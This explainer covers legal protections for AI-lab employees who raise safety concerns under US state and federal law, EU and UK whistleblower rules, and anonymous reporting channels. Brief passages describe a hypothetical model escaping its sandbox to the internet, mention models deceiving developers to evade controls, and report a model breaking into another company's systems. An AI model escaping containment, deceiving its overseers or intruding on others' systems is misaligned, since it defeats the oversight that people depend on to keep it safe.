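The definition of a covered employee excludes far more people, because it includes only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies, but a recruiter does not. An engineer who makes training faster probably doesn't either, even if that engineer is the first to notice something alarming. It is unclear how broadly "addressing" applies, since almost any engineer at a laboratory might sometimes fix a safety problem. Contractors and outside evaluators are also excluded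 because they are not employees.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the state's AI law had narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also faulted the law, but credited it with recognising that staff need a secure way to report concerns and regular reminders of their rights.

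SB 53 gives strong protection to the people it does cover. They can sue for damages, a court order and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). They must show that their whistleblowing probably contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge considering a temporary order, such as one reinstating the employee while the case continues, must take into account the chilling effect on colleagues.

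SB 53 also helps employees it doesn't cover. It requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a published safety promise can itself be illegal. Any employee in California, including the recruiter, can report that violation under section 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves this right. Employees have more to report if the framework makes firm commitments than if it is full of phrases such as "where appropriate".

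SB 53 has two exceptions that matter for military work. It does not count lawful activity of the federal government as a catastrophic risk, however destructive. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An engineer on a Pentagon project would need to know what that contract says about secrecy, but may not be allowed to read it.

It is too early to tell how often employees use SB 53. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of employees' reports.

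### New York and other states

New York protects AI employees through an ordinary employment law, section 740 of its Labor Law. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects workers who report a suspected violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Workers don't need to have a safety job, and the danger doesn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The law also covers former employees and individual contractors who have no employees of their own.

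New York used to protect workers only if they reported a legal violation that endangered public health. Judges routinely dismissed claims about other violations, according to a 2025 decision from the New York State Unified Court System. An amendment that took effect in 2022 was mainly meant to help people who reported those other violations, including tax evasion and sexual harassment. Because either a violation or a danger is now enough, the amendment also protects people who report dangers that break no law, which is the protection AI workers need.

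Section 740 may require people who want to stay anonymous to identify themselves to their employer. To be protected when they report to a public body, they must normally first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow time to fix the problem. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, if they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and won't act.

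Remedies include reinstatement, lost pay and, for willful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages. Retaliation also includes threatening to report a worker or a family member to immigration authorities, which could matter to staff on visas. But a judge can order workers to pay the employer's legal costs if their claim had no basis in law or fact.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, unlike California's law, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Workers will still have more violations to report under section 740 once the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the act,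 according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) copies much of SB 53 but leaves out the risk of a model evading control, as Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes. Its whistleblower section, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars developers from having a rule, policy or contract that allows retaliation, so a company might argue that a single dismissal with no policy behind it is not a violation. The penalty of up to $1,000 is trivial for a frontier developer.

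Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also resembles SB 53, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* adds the state's emergency management agency to the bodies that can receive protected reports. The act creates no right to sue, so staff will have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The same bill amended that law to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

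The state AI laws may not all remain in force. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). General employment laws such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 are less vulnerable to these challenges because they apply to every industry.

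### Example: a model leaves its sandbox

Suppose a researcher at a large, unlisted AI company in San Francisco learns that a model under test has left its sandbox, the isolated computer system meant to contain it. The model reached the internet before engineers shut it down, and nobody was hurt. The researcher believes it will happen again with worse results, and tells a manager, a state office, an outside safety researcher and a newspaper. The company then fires the researcher.

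A model's escape does not by itself mean that the company broke the law. The company may not have to tell the state either, because under SB 53 a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The escape might also count if the model deceived its developers to get around their controls, unless it did so in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

The escape could be evidence of a violation if other facts were present. The company might have promised in its published framework to stop testing after a containment failure, then carried on anyway. The model might also have broken into another company's computers, as an OpenAI model did with Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. It is unsettled who is legally responsible when a model does this, but an employee only needs to reasonably believe that someone broke the law.

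SB 53 protects a report to the manager if the researcher's job includes managing such risks and they reasonably believe that an escape could cause catastrophic harm. That belief is plausible for a model that can attack computer networks, but not for a weak model that sent one unexpected email. If the researcher works on something else, such as making the model better at translation, SB 53 doesn't apply, and they must suspect a violation to use section 1102.5.

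SB 53 protects employees who report to California's Attorney General, but its list of protected recipients omits the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though the law requires that office to collect reports of critical safety incidents, including from the public. An employee who warns the Office of Emergency Services about a danger that breaks no law may have no protection. If the employee suspects a violation, section 1102.5 covers a report to either office, and the federal immunity covers the disclosure of any trade secrets in it, as long as the employee sends it in confidence and only to report the suspected violation.

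Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects this disclosure to an outside researcher, even if the researcher is an expert. The company could fire the employee and perhaps sue them for revealing confidential information. The employee's best defence is that the conversation was an authorised part of their job. Korbak, whom OpenAI later dismissed, says this about his discussions with METR.

None of the whistleblower laws above clearly protects telling a newspaper about the escape either. Sarbanes-Oxley wouldn't help even if the company were listed and the escape suggested shareholder fraud. Boeing fired two auditors after they talked to a Seattle newspaper, and in 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California held that the act doesn't protect disclosures to the media.

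| Recipient | If the escape is dangerous but legal | If the researcher also suspects a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Risk staff only, if the danger is catastrophic | Any employee |
| Attorney General | Risk staff only, if the danger is catastrophic | Any employee |
| Office of Emergency Services | No clear protection | Any employee |
| Outside researcher | No clear protection | No clear protection |
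| Newspaper | No clear protection | No clear protection |

Making all four disclosures also weakens the researcher's protection for the ones the law covers. The company will say that it fired the researcher for going to the newspaper, which is a lawful reason. Under either California law, it would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them for that alone. A company that has consistently dismissed people who leak to the press could probably do so. If the researcher had told only the manager and the Attorney General, the company would need another explanation for the firing.

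New York would protect the researcher's first two disclosures better than California. Section 740 would cover a report to a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger, whatever the researcher's job. If the supervisor did nothing, it would also cover a report to any state agency or member of Congress. Talking to an outside researcher or a newspaper would be as risky as in California.

### Example: a letter against a military contract

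Suppose the same researcher signs a public letter by name, at home on a Saturday. The letter urges the company to refuse a Pentagon contract for autonomous weapons and contains nothing confidential.

The whistleblower laws offer the signers almost no protection. Building weapons for the Pentagon is generally legal, so the signers have no violation to report under section 1102.5. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity and doesn't protect disclosures to the public. The securities laws don't apply because nobody has deceived an investor. The signers don't need trade-secret immunity because nobody has revealed a secret.

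California's political activity law offers the best chance of protection. The state's courts protect actions that promote a social or political cause, according to Legal Aid at Work's *Your Right as an Employee to Engage in Political Activity*, and opposing autonomous weapons seems to qualify. The researcher signed outside working hours, so the company can't easily claim that the researcher neglected their job.

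The company's strongest reply is that the letter attacked one of its business decisions. Firing an engineer for supporting a ban on autonomous weapons would look political, but firing one for publicly urging the company to turn down a large customer could look like an ordinary response to disloyalty, especially if the Pentagon complained or the contract fell through. The signers may have a better case if they address Congress as well as the company and ask for a law that would bind every supplier. Legal Aid at Work also lists "participating in litigation" as a protected activity, so the Google and OpenAI employees who signed the court brief supporting Anthropic probably had firmer protection in California than people who signed only a letter to their employer.

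Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act is a weaker second option. Several employees signed, so they clearly acted together, but the link to working conditions is harder to show. A letter that says only that autonomous weapons are immoral has little connection to the signers' own jobs. A letter that also asks for the right to refuse weapons work without losing pay or promotion has a much stronger claim to protection, because it concerns what the company can make its employees do. Section 7 would not protect a supervisor who signed either letter.

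The same letter would be riskier in New York. The state also protects employees' political activities outside work, but only running for office, campaigning for a candidate, and raising money for a candidate, party or political advocacy group. Signing a letter about a weapons contract is none of these. An engineer who refused to work on the weapon might invoke section 740, which protects people who refuse to take part in a practice they reasonably believe endangers public health or safety. But they would have to persuade a court that a weapon meant for use abroad poses a specific danger to the public.

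## Is stronger protection on the way, or available in Europe?

Members of Congress have proposed three ways to protect AI staff nationwide, but none is known to have become law by early December 2026. Workers in Europe already have more legal protection. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. The United Kingdom has protected workers who report dangers to health or safety since the 1990s, even if the danger breaks no law.

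### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, in May 2025. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass people for reporting either of these:

- **An AI security vulnerability:** a lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.
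- **An AI violation:** a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Workers would only need to reasonably believe that they were reporting one of these. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, considers the protection for warnings about danger the bill's most important feature, because it applies even if no law has been broken. Unlike California's SB 53, the federal bill would protect a recruiter who reported alarming test results, or an engineer who expected a model to help an attacker kill 40 people.

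The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. The list does not include journalists, outside researchers or the public, so the bill would do little for people who sign open letters.

No contract could take these rights away. A company also could not force workers into arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case, before they used the bill's complaint procedure:

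1. The worker complains to the Labor Department. The bill borrows its procedure from a law for airline whistleblowers, which gives them 90 days to file.
2. The worker shows that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.
3. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker can sue in federal court and have a jury trial.

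A worker who wins would get their job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but workers must go through the Labor Department first, so missing the 90-day deadline would probably end the case.

The bill contains no rules on anonymous reports or on keeping a reporter's identity secret. It also protects people only for something they did, so an employee punished for someone else's unsigned tip has no clear claim under the bill. California's general whistleblower law covers employees whose employer believes they made a report, even if they didn't.

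### How specific must a danger be?

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and courts would probably read it the same way in the new bill. Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after she told the Washington Post in 2003 that a shortage of officers was putting the public at risk. She said accidents had increased on a parkway where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm was, and held that the law protected her warning about the parkway. She later got her job back.

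An AI engineer could make a similarly concrete case with test results showing that a model due for release next month gives working instructions for a nerve agent. An engineer who warns that AI research may eventually lead to human extinction describes a far worse harm but would find it much harder to show how likely it is or when it might happen. "A Right to Warn" raised both immediate harms and extinction, and the bill would probably protect reports about immediate harms much better.

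The words "failure to appropriately respond" could cause more trouble. AIWI (2026) wants Congress to delete them because the bill doesn't define them. As the bill is written, workers may need grounds to believe both that a danger exists and that the company has failed to respond to it appropriately. An engineer who discovers a flaw and tells a regulator the same day might not be protected, because the company hasn't had time to respond.

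There is a reasonable case for keeping some requirement that the company responded poorly. Laboratories test models to find dangerous abilities, so a worrying result may mean that the safety process is working. The requirement directs regulators' attention to companies that ignore what they find. But employees often can't tell what executives have done about a problem, so they may hesitate to report it. Congress could avoid this by protecting the warning itself and letting the regulator judge the company's response.

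### What the bill leaves out

Supporters of the bill mostly criticise it for doing too little. In the Lawfare podcast episode *A Right to Warn*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that he saw no giveaway to industry in the bill and that "at most" it didn't go far enough.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that the bill's protection would come too late for someone still deciding whether to speak. It would stop a company from enforcing an NDA against a whistleblower but would not punish the company for writing an NDA that appears to forbid reporting. They cite a March 2026 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that broad NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced. They want AI workers to have an equivalent of SEC Rule 21F-17, which led to an $18 million penalty in one case.

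They also object that the bill protects only people whom a company pays. Volunteer testers and unpaid academics would have no remedy if a laboratory closed their accounts after an embarrassing finding. Staff of outside evaluators such as METR work for the evaluator, so the bill would not clearly stop a laboratory from ending METR's access in response to a METR employee's report. AIWI has also called for better coverage of contracted evaluators and of reports about breaches of state law. Its founder, Karl Koch, is one of Sayidali's co-authors, so the two sets of criticisms are not independent.

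The bill also doesn't mention equity. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer who earns $400,000 a year, cancels $2 million of vested equity, and loses the case a year later. If the court doesn't order the company to restore the equity, the engineer's award before interest and legal costs would depend heavily on how the court classified the equity.

| How the court treats the cancelled equity | Award |
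|---|---|
| As back pay, which the bill doubles | $4.8 million |
| As an ordinary loss | $2.8 million |
| As too speculative to value | $0.8 million |

Under the last reading, the engineer would win the case and still be worse off than a colleague who stayed silent. Sayidali and colleagues say that one sentence naming equity clawbacks as retaliation would settle which reading is right.

Another concern is that protecting more disclosures gives companies less control over their trade secrets, and OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* says legislators must balance the two. The bill would let an employee describe an unreleased model to any of the 535 members of Congress, whose offices may not be equipped to protect such information. That risk is a stronger reason to create a secure channel for technical reports than to reject the bill, whose protections already exclude disclosures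 to the press and the public.

### The defence amendment and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so a proposal attached to it doesn't have to pass on its own. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered independent contractors, including former ones. The amendment's main advantage is therefore that it is more likely to pass.

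Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the much broader Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, the draft would protect employees and independent contractors who lawfully report "a violation of federal AI law", with remedies similar to those in S. 1792. The summary doesn't mention reports of dangers that break no law. Obernolte also sponsors the House version of S. 1792, which would protect those reports.

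The draft would partly make up for this by adding federal rules for AI developers. Those with revenue above $500 million would have to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and hire licensed auditors to check it. Frontier developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Staff could then report a company that broke its plan or hid an incident.

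But for three years the draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development. General employment laws, such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740, would remain in force. SB 53's whistleblower chapter might not, because it is part of a law about AI developers. A risk specialist in San Francisco who can now report a catastrophic but lawful danger might lose that right and gain only a right to report violations. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the draft as raising leading state whistleblower protections to a national standard. That would be true of SB 53 only if the final text also protected warnings about danger.

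Whistleblowers have previously opposed giving up state AI laws in exchange for federal whistleblower protections. According to Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, more than a dozen members of the whistleblower community, including Daniel Kokotajlo, signed a letter urging Congress not to put a ban on state AI laws in a defence bill. They argued that the federal protections were important but not worth the trade.

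| Proposal | Reports it would protect | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 and its House version, H.R. 3460 | Federal violations, security lapses and badly handled dangers | Introduced in 2025; no recorded vote by June 2026 |
| Defence bill amendment | Nearly the same | Offered in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Violations of federal AI law, according to the official summary | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

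Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed S. 1792 as "introduced" more than a year after Grassley proposed it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The defence amendment could be settled sooner, since presidents signed each of the last five annual defence acts in the second half of December.

The Great American AI Act has the most opponents. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups also objected. Much of the dispute is about other parts of the draft, so whistleblower protection could fail along with unrelated provisions. Axios' *What's inside the House draft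 bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

By September, lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI, though McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, expected no quick result. Three senators were negotiating a separate AI safety bill. Sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* said the resignation of an Anthropic researcher was a large part of the senators' motivation.

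### The EU's Whistleblower Directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own law. It covers people who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work. They include employees, freelancers, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and contractors' staff. Someone employed by an outside evaluator therefore has a much clearer claim to protection than under the American bill.

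Speakers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers. They may report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months, or six in justified cases.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the press and the public, which the American bill would not. Someone can speak publicly if they have already reported to an authority and it did not take appropriate action in time. They can skip that step if they have reasonable grounds to believe one of these things:

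- The breach may pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- Reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation.
- The authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because it is colluding with the company or someone may destroy the evidence.

Whoever receives a report must keep the whistleblower's identity secret from everyone except the staff who handle the report, unless the whistleblower explicitly consents. The same applies to any detail that could reveal who they are. An investigation or court case can require disclosure, but the authority must normally warn the whistleblower first. Managers may still guess who made the report once an investigation begins.

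Member states can decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. But if someone reports anonymously and the employer later identifies and punishes them, they have the same protection as someone who gave their name.

In court, a worker only has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court presumes the harm was retaliation unless the employer proves it had proper grounds. This helps workers who can't prove that their employer guessed they had sent an anonymous report. The employer could still win by showing, for example, that it decided to dismiss the worker before they made the report.

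People who meet the directive's conditions also have a defence against claims that they revealed trade secrets or broke an NDA, if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. As in the American bill, they cannot sign these rights away.

The directive's main weakness for AI workers is that it protects them only if they report a breach of EU law, although a breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. Some countries go further. French law, for example, also protects people who report a threat or harm to the general interest, so an engineer at a Paris laboratory may not need to identify a broken rule.

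Human rights law offers some further help. Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a journalist confidential documents about legal but controversial tax arrangements. Luxembourg's courts fined him €1,000. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that the fine violated his freedom of expression, because the public can have a strong interest in learning about lawful conduct. The court also weighs the harm to the employer and whether the speaker could have used another channel. An AI worker who leaked the design of a dangerous model might lose on both points.

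### Breaches of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the act. Before then, the directive protected AI workers only if the conduct they reported also broke another law it covered, such as one on product safety or personal data.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the act, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone many rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until as late as December 2027 or August 2028. The proposal would not change the date Article 87 starts to apply. But companies can't breach the postponed rules until those rules apply, so staff would have no breaches of them to report before then.

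That matters less at the leading laboratories, because duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

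Because of these duties, some dangerous conduct that would be lawful in most of the United States is unlawful in the EU. Suppose a company's tests show that its model can help attackers disable power grids, but the company sells the model in Europe and does almost nothing to prevent this. An employee could reasonably believe that the company has failed to reduce a systemic risk, and report that failure as a breach.

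The argument is weaker for models that are never released, because the act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. It also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 87 would therefore give little protection to staff who object to a contract for autonomous weapons.

A voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose models depends less on breaches. One of the signs it lists of a healthy approach to risk is that a company doesn't retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. A worker can't sue under it, but could point to a company's signature when arguing that a dismissal was unjustified.

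### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblowing tool on 24 November 2025. People can anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language. The tool encrypts reports and provides an inbox where senders can follow progress and answer the office's questions without revealing who they are.

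The directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as people who report to national authorities, but workers enforce that protection through a member state's courts and employment law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool to anonymously report a model sold in Europe, but if identified and fired, would probably struggle to challenge the dismissal under, say, German law.

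### Protected disclosures in the United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the directive's deadline and has kept its own system, which dates from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. That system applies to staff at Google DeepMind in London and at the British offices of American AI labs.

A worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several listed problems. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations and danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The danger doesn't have to be illegal, catastrophic or in Britain, so a DeepMind researcher who learns that a model could cause deaths abroad doesn't have to identify a broken rule.

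However, the danger must be "likely". In a 2004 case about a different problem on the list, an employment appeal tribunal interpreted that word as more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 5% might seem to fail this test. The researcher could argue that the law requires only that people are likely to be endangered, not that they are likely to be harmed, and that a 5% chance of death is already a danger. This argument is plausible, but British courts have not settled it for AI.

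To qualify for protection, a disclosure must also contain information. "This model failed its containment test twice and managers released it anyway" has enough factual content. "Our leaders are reckless" probably does not, so the law leaves much of what people write in open letters unprotected.

The conditions become stricter as the information moves further from the employer:

- **To the employer or a lawyer:** The ordinary conditions are enough for an employer, and fewer apply when a worker seeks legal advice.
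- **To an official recipient on a government list:** The worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within the recipient's responsibilities.
- **To anyone else, including a journalist:** The worker must also not be acting for personal gain, and going outside must be reasonable. Usually the worker must have raised the matter already, or reasonably fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. If the problem is exceptionally serious, the worker can skip the usual earlier steps.

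No regulator on the government's list is dedicated to advanced AI. The Health and Safety Executive handles work-related risks to the public, which might be broad enough to include advanced AI, but it has no special responsibility for AI models. The list also includes Members of Parliament but not the EU's AI Office, so a London employee who reports to the AI Office has to meet the stricter conditions for outside disclosures. The same employee could report a breach of the AI Act to a DeepMind manager under the ordinary conditions, because UK law also covers breaches of foreign legal obligations.

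Any agreement is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, so the non-disparagement clause that many DeepMind employees signed can't stop them from reporting a qualifying danger. It may still restrict ordinary criticism.

A UK worker dismissed for whistleblowing can claim regardless of length of service, and compensation has no upper limit. A worker who applies within seven days can also ask a tribunal to order that their pay continue until the full hearing, if the claim looks likely to succeed. But the disclosure must have been the main reason for the dismissal, which is harder to establish than the American bill's requirement that it contributed. The UK also lacks the EU's specific rule for anonymous reporters, so a worker has to show that the employer knew or believed they had made the disclosure.

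### One warning under three laws

Suppose an employee learns that, in internal tests, a model can reliably break into hospital networks. Managers have put off stronger containment until after a product launch. Nobody has been hurt, and no specific law forbids the tests. For each law in the table, the employee is assumed to work where that law applies.

| Question | S. 1792, if enacted | EU law | UK law |
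|---|---|---|---|
| Is a lawful danger enough? | Yes, if it is substantial and specific and managers responded badly | Generally no; the employee must reasonably suspect a breach, which is uncertain for an unreleased model | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes people are likely to be endangered |
| Can the employee tell a manager? | Yes | Yes, if they suspect a breach | Yes |
| Can they tell an authority? | Yes, including any member of Congress | Yes, including the AI Office, if they suspect a breach | Yes, if the recipient is on the official list and responsible for the matter |
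| Can they tell a newspaper? | No | Only if they suspect a breach and an authority failed to act, or an exception applies | Only under the strictest conditions, which are easier to meet if the danger is exceptionally serious |
| What if they report anonymously and the employer finds out? | Ordinary protection, with no special rule | The directive expressly guarantees full protection | Ordinary protection, with no special rule |
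| What must they prove after a dismissal? | That the report contributed to it | That they reported and then lost their job; the employer must justify the dismissal | Enough for a tribunal to find that the report was the main reason |
| Can an NDA prevent a protected report? | No | No | No |

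## How can someone raise a concern without a name, and does it work?

AI workers can take a concern to their employer, a regulator, a support group or a journalist without making their names public. Anonymity makes a worker harder to punish, but it makes the report harder to investigate and a later retaliation claim harder to win. Public letters with many unnamed signers have a mixed record. One gave California lawmakers an argument for regulation. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees asked their companies to refuse certain military uses, but both companies later made agreements with the Pentagon.

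### Company hotlines

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to let their risk staff report catastrophic dangers, or violations of the act, anonymously within the company. After receiving a report, the company must tell the reporter every month how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. A company can send monthly updates to an unnamed person only through a two-way system, such as an online inbox that the reporter opens with a code.

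Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff can use an anonymous Integrity Line that the company's compliance team manages. OpenAI says it has no access to data that would identify an anonymous user, and that it sends any questions through the line. This promise covers only the line's own records, so an employee who writes the report on a company laptop may still leave traces that OpenAI can see.

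OpenAI treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, though it may not investigate a vague report. For an AI safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline, so a researcher who reports that executives knowingly took a reckless risk might learn only that the proper executives had considered the risk.

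AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy from any frontier AI company. AIWI notes that the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, although the company may provide both anyway. OpenAI goes further than the law in not limiting its anonymous line to risk staff. AIWI also warns that employees may be unable to enforce a company's promise not to retaliate where it goes beyond what statutes already guarantee.

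Other companies have published less. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said in a Future of Life Institute survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that they accept anonymous reports, but xAI specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. Google DeepMind described the firmest deadlines, with seven days to acknowledge a report, 30 to give an update and 90 to reach a final outcome. Outsiders can't check most of these answers, because the companies keep much of the detail in internal policies. Anthropic has published one policy, but AIWI found that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous AI. Anthropic takes anonymous reports through a tool from NAVEX, an outside firm.

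No leading AI lab appears to publish how many reports it receives or how many it confirms. The first official figures should come from California's Attorney General, who will publish yearly summaries starting in 2027, but they will cover only reports that employees make to the state.

### Regulators

SB 53 also lets risk staff use the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. State law keeps a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The Attorney General may later pass the report to state lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, officials must consider trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but SB 53 doesn't require them to consider whether the report reveals who wrote it. Someone on a small team therefore has reason to leave out details that only one or two people know.

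New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has opened a portal where AI workers can report unsafe conduct confidentially, according to *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (Laguerre, 2026). The EU's AI Office goes further by accepting anonymous reports.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a long-established system for people who want to stay hidden and still claim a reward:

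1. The whistleblower signs a form and gives it to a lawyer, who checks their identity and keeps the form.
2. The lawyer sends the SEC the information without the name.
3. SEC staff put any questions to the lawyer.
4. The whistleblower reveals their identity to the SEC before it pays an award.

People can also send the SEC an anonymous tip without a lawyer, but then they can't claim an award. The agency received 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, but more than 14,000 came from just two people, so the total is a poor guide to how many insiders come forward. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that the people who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts in July 2024 stayed unnamed in public, even though the Washington Post obtained their letter. This route suits only concerns about securities violations.

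### Support groups and lawyers

Workers often don't know whether a problem is serious enough to report. AIWI's *Third Opinion* is a free-standing advice service that lets them ask independent experts without disclosing anything confidential:

1. The worker opens an online form through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address, and asks a question that identifies neither them nor their employer.
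2. The worker receives a code for logging back in. AIWI stores no email addresses, so it can't send notifications.
3. AIWI helps refine the question and agrees with the worker on which experts to approach.
4. AIWI passes on the experts' answers and any further questions.
5. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

AIWI gives the example of Tom, an imaginary employee who worries that his laboratory doesn't publish its model tests. He asks experts what should determine whether any laboratory publishes such tests, without describing his own laboratory, then compares their answers with what he knows. This protects him, but the experts can't assess facts they haven't seen, so he must still judge his own case.

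AIWI advises people to avoid work devices, connect from a public network they don't regularly use, and disguise their writing style with an AI model that runs on their own computer. AIWI says it can't guarantee anonymity, partly because it doesn't control the worker's device.

Consulting outside experts directly can be riskier. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), by AIWI's founder, quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn. Balesni said he was told the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information.

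If the worker is still concerned, AIWI can help them find a lawyer and money for legal costs, according to its *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*. A worker can usually speak much more freely to their own lawyer than to an outside expert, because the lawyer must keep the conversation confidential. The company's lawyers may receive internal complaints, but they have a duty to the company rather than the employee.

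### Journalists

Journalists can publish concerns that no regulator has the power to act on, including dangerous practices that are legal. But their sources depend on them to be discreet and to keep notes and messages secure.

The law gives journalists only partial help in keeping a source's name secret. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not excuse reporters from testifying to a grand jury about their sources. Many states, including California, have shield laws that protect reporters in state proceedings, but these don't bind federal prosecutors. In 2025 the Justice Department dropped a policy that had largely kept prosecutors from seeking reporters' records in leak investigations. Whistleblower law will rarely prevent an American AI company from firing a source it identifies.

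### The trade-off between hiding and protection

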